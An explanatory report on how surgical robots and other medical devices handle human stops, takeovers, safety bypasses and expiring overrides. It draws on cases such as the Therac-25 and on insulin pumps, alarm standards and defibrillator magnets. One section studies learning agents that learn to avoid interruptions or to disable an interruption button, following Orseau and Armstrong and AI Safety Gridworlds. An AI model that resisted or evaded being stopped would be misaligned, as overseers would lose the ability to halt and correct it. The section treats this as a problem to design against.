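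Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the system stays stable if the switches are slow enough on average. The number of switches N in any period of length T must satisfy:

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, roughly the average time between switches, and N₀ is an allowance for short bursts. With τ = 1.4 seconds and N₀ = 3, control could change hands at most 13 times in any 14 seconds. Kundu and Chatterjee (2017) point out in *Stabilizing switching signals* that N₀ does not renew with each interval. Over a whole operation, the total can be at most three more than one switch every 1.4 seconds would give.

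To find a safe τ, engineers give each controller an error score, which is zero when the arm is where it should be and rises as it moves away. Kundu and Chatterjee give this condition for the error to die out:

τ > ln(μ)/λ

- **μ** is the largest factor by which the new controller's score can exceed the old one's at a switch.
- **λ** is the rate at which each controller shrinks its own score between switches.
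- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

During a gap of τ seconds, the score shrinks to e^(−λτ) times its starting value, and the next switch multiplies it by at most μ. The score falls overall if μ × e^(−λτ) is less than 1, which rearranges to the condition above.

Suppose μ = 2 and λ = 0.5 per second. Then τ must exceed 0.693/0.5, or about 1.4 seconds. If control switches every 2 seconds, the score falls by at least 26% with each gap and switch, and after five of them it is at most 22% of its starting value. If control switches every second, the score could rise by 21% each time and reach 2.6 times its starting value after five. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so faster switching might still be stable.

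If the error grows under one of the controllers, the spacing has to be longer. For example, if the error grows at 0.5 per second for a fifth of the time and shrinks at the same rate for the rest, the required average spacing rises from 1.4 to 2.3 seconds.

Engineers should also be careful about replacing a strict minimum gap between switches with an average gap of the same length. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a spacing that is safe as a minimum is unsafe as an average. If tests show that a robot is stable whenever switches are at least a second apart, that does not show that it is stable under bursts of switches that average one per second.

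The theory has two important gaps for surgery. Stability means that the error eventually dies out, but with μ = 2, a burst of three switches could first multiply the score by eight, which may be unsafe when the instrument is two millimetres from a tumour. The theory also assumes that both controllers are steering towards the same target, but a surgeon who takes over because the robot's plan is wrong is steering towards a different one. The result is therefore more useful for routine handovers than for overrides that correct the robot's plan.

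### Putting the delay on resumption

The formula limits the number of switches but doesn't require a delay before every one. Each interruption involves two switches, one into the hold and one back to autonomous motion. In the example, the robot could obey every stop immediately and then wait at least 2.8 seconds before resuming. The average time between switches would be long enough even if somebody stopped the robot again the instant it moved. The same rule works for takeovers, where the robot gives up control immediately but has to wait before getting it back.

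The 2.8-second wait adds almost no delay when a surgeon decides to resume, because checking the tissue takes longer than that. It matters more if software resumes the task automatically. Hespanha and Morse also analyse hysteresis, which spaces out switches without a timer. The program changes controllers only when another's error score is lower by a set proportion. A surgical robot could similarly signal for help when its confidence falls below 60% but offer to resume only when it rises above 80%.

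### The Therac-25's five presses

The case for a limit is stronger for safety bypasses, because refusing one leaves the machine halted. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had such a limit, but it did not protect patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which massive overdoses caused deaths and serious injuries.

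After a serious error, the Therac-25 suspended treatment, and the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a lesser error it only paused, and the operator could press P, for "proceed", to continue with the same settings. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, operators could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment and required a reset.

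Open Textbooks for Hong Kong recounts an accident in Ontario on 26 July 1985. The machine shut down five seconds into a patient's treatment, and the screen showed a tilt error, a treatment pause and "no dose". The operator pressed P, expecting the machine to deliver the dose, but it shut down in the same way. The operator retried four times in all, which was within the machine's limit on retries. The "no dose" message was wrong, and the patient received an overdose.

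A cap of five overrides was too high for a fault that could injure a patient on any press. If each override carried a 2% risk of harm, five would carry a risk of nearly 10%. The cap also didn't require anyone to find the cause until the last press. Even a lower cap would have helped only if somebody could then diagnose the fault, but some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain.

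Pauses were also routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If a clinic like that treated 20 patients a day and the count restarted with each patient, operators would press P about twice per patient and stay below the cap on average. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She also said her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

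A cap on overrides of a surgical robot should be low and apply to each fault separately. The hospital should also count the same fault across patients, since a sensor that fails once in each of 20 operations would never reach a cap of two overrides per operation.

### Painkiller pumps

Patient-controlled painkiller pumps limit a different kind of command, the patient's request for a dose of an opioid. After the patient presses a button and gets a dose, the pump will not deliver another for a set time, called the lockout, so that each dose has time to work.

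Small changes in the lockout do not seem to affect patients much. In *The influence of lockout intervals and drug selection on patient-controlled analgesia* (1995), researchers randomly assigned 78 women recovering from gynaecological surgery to a short or long lockout, of 7 or 11 minutes for morphine and 5 or 8 minutes for fentanyl. Pain and anxiety did not differ with lockout length. The intervals differed by only three or four minutes, so the trial does not support very long lockouts.

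Lockouts have not prevented other kinds of error. Drug Topics' *USP Drug Safety Review* reports 5,377 records of medication errors involving patient-controlled analgesia pumps between September 1998 and August 2003, of which 425 (7.9%) were harmful. In *Programming errors contribute to death from patient-controlled analgesia*, Vicente, Kada-Bekhaled and colleagues (2003) investigated one death and estimated that such errors kill between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 338,800 patients who use a pump, according to *Acute Pain Management*. In the fatal case, staff used a syringe with 5 mg of morphine per millilitre instead of the prescribed 1 mg, an error that can make every dose five times too strong even when the lockout timer works correctly.

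Lockouts are still a good idea on patient-controlled opioid pumps, because doses add up in the body and a refused press usually means a few more minutes of pain. These reasons do not apply to stopping a robot, because stops do not add up in the same way and refusing one can cause an injury within seconds. Safety bypasses are more like doses, because each one exposes the patient to the same fault again.

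The pumps can record requests that they refuse. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, a comparison of two types of pump, reports the doses that patients requested during the lockout as well as those they received. A surgical robot with a rate limit should also log refused commands, since repeated refusals may mean that the limit is wrong.

### Robots that learn from interruptions

Frequent stops can also change the behaviour of a robot that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only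 about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

If supervisors keep stopping a surgical robot when it makes a correct but alarming-looking cut, the robot might learn to avoid that cut. In principle, it could also learn to prevent them from stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

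For this to work, the agent must still get to try everything often enough. If people interrupt it every time it reaches a certain situation, it never learns what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the interruptions partly random. When someone presses the button, the agent obeys with probability θ, which rises towards 1 over time. One schedule that satisfies their proof is:

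θ = 1 − c/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent would ignore half of all presses the first time it is in a situation, one in 10 the 25th time and one in 100 the 2,500th time.

This amounts to a limit on stops, which would be unacceptable in an operating theatre because the robot would ignore the most presses when it had the least experience. The limit is necessary only while the robot is learning. Orseau and Armstrong note that people can interrupt an agent freely once it has learned the best behaviour. A manufacturer could let the robot learn in simulation and on models, then freeze its program before it operates on patients.

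The effect of overrides on learning also depends on the learning method. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action next, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the agent's actual next action, even if it was forced, and so learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

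*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a simple test. An agent crossing a grid has a 50% chance of being interrupted on one square, but it can step on a button that disables the interruption. An agent that only maximises its reward will use the button, whereas a safely interruptible one will not. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents learning together, because interruptions may change what the group learns. A robot with a separate learning program for each arm could have this problem.

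Deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data is unsafe. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which this makes the agent prefer the route that leads to interruptions. Suppose one way of approaching a tumour works half the time, and the supervisor has to stop the robot the other half. If engineers delete the stopped attempts, this dangerous approach will appear to work every time.

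These incentives are less of a concern for a robot like SRT-H, which learned by copying human demonstrations, so stopping it doesn't reduce any reward. But retraining it only on uninterrupted operations could still bias what it learns.

### Do intervention counts discourage people from stepping in?

People can learn to avoid interruptions too, if a stop makes their results look worse. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes all eight of the robot's pig gallbladder operations as completed "without human intervention". A single intervention would have cut the share completed without one to 87.5%.

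*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot paused automatically for people to load clips or change tools, and that these planned pauses did not count as interventions. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot also corrected itself about six times per operation, or nearly 50 times over eight operations. A supervisor might have stepped in on any of those occasions.

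One video on the *SRT-H* project page (2025) shows the robot moving to clip both tubes at once before it corrects itself and clips only one. Waiting to see whether the robot recovers makes sense on dead tissue, but in a living patient, clipping the wrong tube could cause a serious injury. A supervisor who stopped the robot early in that case would be doing the job well, even if the robot would have recovered.

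There is no sign that anyone in this experiment held back from intervening. On the project page, the researchers argue that autonomous systems should be easy to intervene in, and that interventions should ideally help the system learn. But if hospitals or manufacturers adopt "no interventions" as a target, supervisors will have an obvious incentive to wait longer before intervening. No study seems to have measured whether such a target has this effect.

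In the kidney trials, a simple success rate would count the operation that a person halted as a failure, just like the three that ended in a puncture, even though a supervisor should get credit for stopping a bad cut.

Some researchers already record stops separately. *EndoRSI* (2026), which tested an endoscope robot in pig windpipes, classifies each attempt as a success, an ordinary failure or an emergency stop. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) distinguishes pauses by length. It treats pauses under a minute, such as those to clean the camera, as a normal part of surgery, and associates pauses over three minutes with redeploying the robot. Between its two gallbladder operations, short pauses fell from seven to four, but long ones rose from two to three. The total fell from nine to seven, which would suggest an improvement even though the more disruptive long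 pauses had increased.

Trials should report harm, completed operations and interventions separately. Reviewers could then judge from the recording whether each intervention was necessary, preferably without knowing how the operation ended.

### A hard cap or a trigger?

A high number of overrides is useful information even when it's a bad reason to refuse a command. The robot can use the count to trigger a pause, a second opinion or a later review instead of blocking the next override.

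In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)*, Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested a painkiller pump that works partly this way, though it responds to the patient's condition as well as the number of doses. Its lockout starts at seven minutes. If the patient's oxygen level or heart rate falls too low, the pump pauses, and the lockout becomes longer once the patient recovers. If the readings become critical, the pump stops until a nurse or doctor reviews the patient and restarts it.

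The pump paused for 14 of the 19 patients and made an emergency stop for 10. All the patients were satisfied, and none had a serious breathing problem. But the study had no comparison group, and Sng and colleagues acknowledge that interference with the sensors could cause false alerts. A trigger that fires in most cases may become as routine as the Therac-25's pauses, so designers should test how often it fires needlessly.

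Each response has a drawback in robotic surgery. A pause does little harm if the robot has already stopped, but it is dangerous if it delays controlling a bleed. A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone who has not been watching the same screen and making the same assumptions, but such a person may not be nearby. A later review doesn't protect the current patient.

Hard caps still make sense for some safety bypasses, as long as the team can remove the instruments. If a robot reached its cap while its jaws were closed on an artery, a complete lockout would leave the patient attached to it. The cap should block further autonomous cutting but let the surgeon move the instruments manually, release the grip and withdraw.

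The limits below are judgements, and a manufacturer would need to test the numbers on its own robot.

| Command | Hard limit | What a high count should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | None | A suggestion to slow down or continue by hand, and a review after the operation |
| Takeover | None | A review of whether the robot suits this task or this patient |
| Resumption | A short wait after every stop or takeover | After the third in one operation, a second person's agreement before autonomous motion |
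| Safety bypass | One or two for the same fault, with movements needed for withdrawal exempt | A call to an engineer, and a check for the same fault in other operations |

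## Should an override expire?

Even a robot that accepts every stop needs a rule for how each one ends. The machinery rules require an emergency stop to stay latched until a person resets it, but manufacturers have to decide whether a takeover, a safety bypass or a brief hold should expire after a set time.

### What happens when the time runs out

When a hold expires, the robot could resume what it was doing, ask the surgeon whether to continue, call someone else to take over, or move to a safer hold, for instance by lifting a free instrument tip off the tissue.

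Automatic resumption can be the worst of these. Suppose a surgeon stops the kidney robot because a small artery has started to bleed, then pulls the tissue aside to find it. If the hold expires after 60 seconds, the needle resumes a path that the software planned before the tissue moved. The kidney robot punctured tumours when it relied on an outdated picture, even though nobody had moved the tissue by hand.

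But an endless hold can also be the worst choice. Surgeons often try to release the clamp on the kidney's blood supply within about 25 to 30 minutes. Suppose a false alarm stops the robot 12 minutes after clamping, and the team spends 20 minutes on the phone with the manufacturer. The arm stays still, but the kidney has now gone 32 minutes without blood. A timer would help if, after a few minutes, it prompted the team to resume, finish by hand or release the clamp.

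Calling somebody else helps only if that person can finish the task, and lifting the tip is dangerous if the jaws are closed on a vessel. Asking again therefore seems the best default, with the robot staying still if nobody answers.

Some holds end whether or not the designer wants them to, for example when the battery supporting a disconnected Versius arm runs out. A robot with such a limit should show the team how much time is left.

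### Insulin pumps that restart by themselves

Some of the best evidence on a stop that expires comes from insulin pumps worn by people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, especially during sleep, so pumps with low-glucose suspend stop delivery when a sensor reading falls to a set level. If the wearer does nothing, delivery restarts after two hours at the programmed rate.

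The suspension has to end because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A patient who sleeps through the pump's alarm cannot be relied on to restart it.

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested the feature in the ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 patients prone to low glucose at night to three months with or without it. A measure combining how far glucose fell at night and for how long was 37.5% lower with the feature. Patients with the feature averaged 1.5 low-glucose events at night per week, compared with 2.2 for those without it, while average glucose control was much the same in both groups. Four patients had a severe low-glucose episode, all in the group without the feature,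 and nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis.

Half of the night-time suspensions lasted less than 12 minutes, presumably because the patient woke up and intervened. About a fifth lasted the full two hours, and these show what happens when a stop expires.

| Sensor glucose | When insulin restarted | Two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg per decilitre (low) | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| 70 to 200 | 64.8% | 70.2% |
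| Above 200 (high) | 2.2% | 26.0% |

In a third of the full suspensions, the pump resumed while the reason for stopping was still there. This seems to have done little harm, though Bergenstal and colleagues did not know whether patients had eaten in the meantime. Insulin also takes effect gradually, which leaves time for glucose to recover after a premature restart, whereas a needle that restarts too early cuts immediately.

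The trial compared pumps with and without the feature, so it does not show that two hours is better than one or three. Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial and employed three of the researchers.

Newer pumps are designed to stop insulin earlier. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G suspends insulin when glucose is approaching the wearer's low limit and is forecast to be within 20 mg per decilitre of it in 30 minutes. Insulin delivery still resumes within two hours if the wearer does not intervene. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of treatment in children and adolescents, reports that high glucose and ketoacidosis are infrequent with pumps that suspend insulin.

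The latest systems automatically raise and lower insulin delivery throughout the day, so they depend less on one long suspension with a fixed end. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, an October 2026 review, found that they generally kept glucose in the target range for longer without causing more low readings. Severe episodes were too rare for firm conclusions.

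A surgical robot could similarly end a hold when its sensors indicate that the danger has passed. But a glucose sensor measures the danger directly, and a slightly wrong reading still shows whether glucose is low or recovering. The kidney robot's estimate of the tumour margin is off by about 2 mm on average, which is too inaccurate for the robot to decide by itself that cutting is safe again.

### Magnets over implanted defibrillators

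An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. During surgery, it can mistake the current from an electric cutting tool for such a rhythm. An unnecessary shock may make the patient jerk, which would be especially dangerous with a robot's instruments inside the body.

Staff can turn off an implanted defibrillator's shocks by placing a magnet over the device. On most models, removing the magnet ends this override. Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, describe several exceptions. Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, found another when they tested 15 defibrillators on a heart simulator. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* describes a setting that keeps shocks off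 after the magnet is removed.

| Manufacturer | Exception |
|---|---|
| Biotronik | Shocks come back on after eight hours, even with the magnet in place |
| Biotronik | The magnet has no effect for five to seven minutes after staff have checked the device electronically |
| Microport | Shocks may stay off for up to 2.5 minutes after removal if the device had charged just before staff applied the magnet |
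| Boston Scientific, some models | An optional setting keeps shocks off after removal |
| Abbott and Boston Scientific | Staff can program the device to ignore magnets |

Biotronik's eight-hour limit protects a patient if everyone forgets to remove the magnet, but in a very long operation it could turn the shocks back on while the surgeon is still cutting with electric current. It can also harm a dying patient whose doctors used a magnet because nobody was available to reprogram the device. Lifting the magnet briefly and replacing it restarts the eight hours, but Kreimer and colleagues consider this impractical in palliative care. They recommend switching the shocks off properly within that time.

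Overrides that last too long have also caused trouble. *Unintentional deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators in health care settings* (2002) describes four patients in whom a deliberately applied magnet inadvertently altered the device's detection of fast rhythms. Staff may have mistaken three of the defibrillators for pacemakers, which respond to magnets differently. Unusual features of one manufacturer's device also contributed, according to the report. A 2005 notice on the FDA website warned that a magnetic switch in some Guidant devices could stick closed, in effect prolonging a temporary override indefinitely, and that in some cases this had prevented the devices from treating fast rhythms.

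Magnets can also trigger the override by accident. In *Magnets in Cell Phones and Smart Watches May Affect Pacemakers*, the FDA advises keeping phones and smart watches at least 15 cm from an implanted device. A survey of 119 hospitals and other institutions, cited in *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets*, found 31 magnet responses among 2,411 heart devices implanted in the abdomen. Eleven happened at schools, where children may hold a tablet against their stomach. An override that ends when the magnet moves away is much safer in these accidents than one that somebody has to cancel, because the child may not know that anything has happened.

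Staff also need to know whether an override is still active. Many Boston Scientific defibrillators beep for as long as the magnet is in place. Medtronic's tone lasts only 10 to 30 seconds, so the magnet could later slip off without anyone noticing. A surgical robot should show that a temporary override is active for as long as it lasts and signal clearly when it ends.

### Silenced alarms

IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for alarms on medical equipment, allows alarms to be silenced either temporarily or indefinitely. Har-El's *Subclause 6.8*, an annotated extract from the standard's rationale, explains that manufacturers had used words such as "silence" for both. The committee therefore chose "paused" for a state that ends by itself and "off" for one that lasts until somebody ends it.

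The standard restricts switching off all of a patient's alarms indefinitely. According to Har-El's *Global indefinite ALARM SIGNAL inactivation states*, a manufacturer can offer this only if its risk assessment finds it acceptable, and the equipment must give a reminder signal. Only the organisation responsible for the equipment, usually the hospital, can enable the function, and the nurse or doctor using the monitor must not be able to change that setting. Har-El's *Subclause 6.8.5* explains that a dashed cross on the screen marks a timed pause.

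Even a short pause can be too long. *The Role of POCUS and Monitoring Systems during Emergency Pericardial Effusion* describes a death in a neonatal intensive care unit. A nurse meant to silence a baby's alarms but pressed the neighbouring button, which paused all of them for three minutes. During the pause, the baby's blood pressure fell and his heart stopped, and staff found out too late to save him. The unit then worked with the manufacturer to shorten the pause to one minute.

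A shorter pause limits how long a mistake lasts if someone presses the wrong button, but it does not prevent the mistake. If the pause is too short for the task, staff will have to keep renewing it. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* measures the share of alarm pauses that staff end before the three-minute limit, as they should when they leave the bedside. It also counts pauses in quick succession as one, because three minutes may have been too short for the procedure. A surgical robot's log could record early endings and renewals in the same way to help set the length of its pauses.

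### Expiry of a safety bypass

The effect of an override expiring matters more than the exact length of its timer. When an alarm pause expires, the patient regains a protection, but when a stop expires, the machine resumes the action that somebody wanted to halt.

A safety bypass on a surgical robot should normally expire, much as a paused alarm turns itself back on. But expiry can also be dangerous. Suppose a surgeon gets 30 seconds to cross a software boundary and reach a bleeding vessel, but needs 40. If the boundary comes back while the instrument's jaws are closing on the vessel, the robot may freeze the instrument or push it away.

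The robot should instead warn the surgeon before the time runs out and let them renew the bypass with one deliberate action. If they don't renew it, the robot could block autonomous cutting immediately but restore the boundary only after the surgeon has steered the instrument back inside it. Renewals would count towards any cap on bypasses.

### Controls that a person has to keep holding

With a hold-to-run control, the machine moves by itself only while a person keeps a pedal, trigger or button pressed. Letting go stops it, so the person's consent to the motion expires almost immediately unless they keep renewing it.

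Zimmer Biomet's ROSA robots use this kind of control. The arm moves to its planned position only while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal. The da Vinci has a related safeguard, though the surgeon steers all its movements. Its instruments follow the hand controls only while a sensor detects the surgeon's head at the viewer.

A hold-to-run robot stops if the surgeon faints or walks away, whereas a robot with a veto period goes ahead if nobody responds. Letting go may also be quicker than finding a button. If letting go took the kidney robot's supervisor 0.25 seconds instead of the 0.75 seconds assumed earlier, the needle would travel 1 mm less at its usual cutting speed.

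Hold-to-run has several weaknesses:

- **Accidental release.** A foot can slip, so releasing the pedal should trigger a gentle hold with the grips unchanged.
- **Inattention.** A pressed pedal shows that a foot is there, but the surgeon may be looking elsewhere or trusting the robot too much.
- **Fatigue.** Holding a pedal through a 12-minute operation is tiring, and people may look for ways to wedge it down.
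- **Clenching.** A startled person may press harder instead of letting go. Many industrial robots have a three-position switch for this reason, which stops the robot if the operator either releases it or squeezes it hard.

It also suits bone cutting better than vessel sealing, where releasing the pedal should stop the arm but let the seal finish.

### RoboAssist's two kinds of ending

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot, tested in simulated operations, that fetches instruments and supplies and hands them to a surgeon. Some of its interruptions end by themselves, but its emergency stop does not.

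The software slows the robot as it walks towards the area around the surgeon and stops it at the boundary. The robot can speed up again once it has enough clearance. If an AI model that interprets camera images detects unexpected movement or a person who is too close during a handover, the robot breaks off the handover and moves away. It can resume only when the model classifies the scene as safe again.

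A separate program monitors the robot's joints for abnormal force, excessive speed and persistent shaking. Any of these triggers the emergency stop, which follows this rule:

Stopped now = fault now, or (stopped a moment ago and no recovery signal)

If an arm hits something and the force then returns to normal, "fault now" becomes false, but the robot stays stopped because it was stopped a moment ago. Only an external recovery signal can clear the stop, and it has no effect while the fault is present. The rule contains no timer, so the stop never expires on its own.

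The distinction makes sense because a person who comes too close may step back, which removes the reason for stopping. An abnormal force, however, may mean that the robot has hit someone or broken a part, and a normal reading a second later does not rule out either.

The automatic endings have weaknesses, however. On average, the image-based monitor took 4.8 seconds to respond to a hazard and the force sensors took 0.02 seconds, though these times are not directly comparable because they start from different triggers. If the monitor wrongly judged a scene safe, the robot might resume and then take several seconds to stop again. Jia and colleagues do not report how often the robot resumed when it should have waited.

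The boundary rule has a different problem. As written, it reduces every walking command to zero once the robot is at or inside the boundary, even a command to back away. The robot could then stay in the surgeon's way, and a stop that is supposed to end by itself could last until the surgeon moved or somebody else intervened.

In five tests where the cameras could not see the hazard, the robot responded every time with the force-and-motion program on, but only twice with it off. Five tests are too few to establish how reliable the program is, but they support having a stop that does not depend on the cameras.

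### Making it easy to resume

People may avoid using a latched stop if clearing it takes a long time. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when it means a costly interruption and a slow restart, and instead let the machine carry on or find a way around it. A surgeon who expected a restart to take up to 30 minutes, the longest estimate for the da Vinci 5, would have good reason to hesitate before using the stop.

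Herrmann proposes an additional control that briefly interrupts the machine without shutting it down. The interruption always ends after a set time or when a specific event occurs, and users can end it early. Everyone affected should be able to see when it starts and ends.

One of his examples is the automatic braking system in lorries, which sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch the system off when this happens and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it for a short time would avoid this.

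The example is convincing for making safety bypasses expire, because the driver regains a protection when the bypass ends, but it does not justify restarting a surgical cutter automatically. Herrmann's argument about cost still applies to stops, and a robot can make it easy to resume without doing so automatically. It could keep its computers running, show what has changed since the stop, and let the surgeon resume with one deliberate action after the team confirms it is safe.

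Herrmann also considers shared machines. If someone adds extra water to one cup from an office coffee machine, the next person should still get the usual amount. Similarly, a safety bypass on a surgical robot should end with the operation at the latest, so that the next team does not start with a limit switched off. If teams keep bypassing the same limit, the manufacturer should consider changing it.

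The argument is mostly theoretical. Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical studies have established the requirements for such controls, and that experiments are difficult because the situations are rare and hard to reproduce. A useful simulator study would test whether surgeons stop a robot sooner when they know resuming takes five seconds instead of five minutes.

| Override | What expiry would do | Evidence |
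|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Restart a machine that somebody halted as a last resort | ISO 13850 rules it out, and RoboAssist's stop stays latched |
| Brief hold | Resume on tissue that may have moved, unless the timer only prompts the team | No surgical trial; a third of full insulin suspensions ended with glucose still low |
| Takeover | Return control to the robot, possibly in the middle of a stitch | No direct evidence |
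| Safety bypass | Restore an alarm or limit, possibly at a bad moment | The death during an alarm pause shows the danger of a long bypass; Biotronik's eight-hour limit can end one too soon |
| Consent to autonomous motion | Stop the robot when the surgeon lets go | ROSA robots use hold-to-run, but no trial appears to compare it with a stop button |
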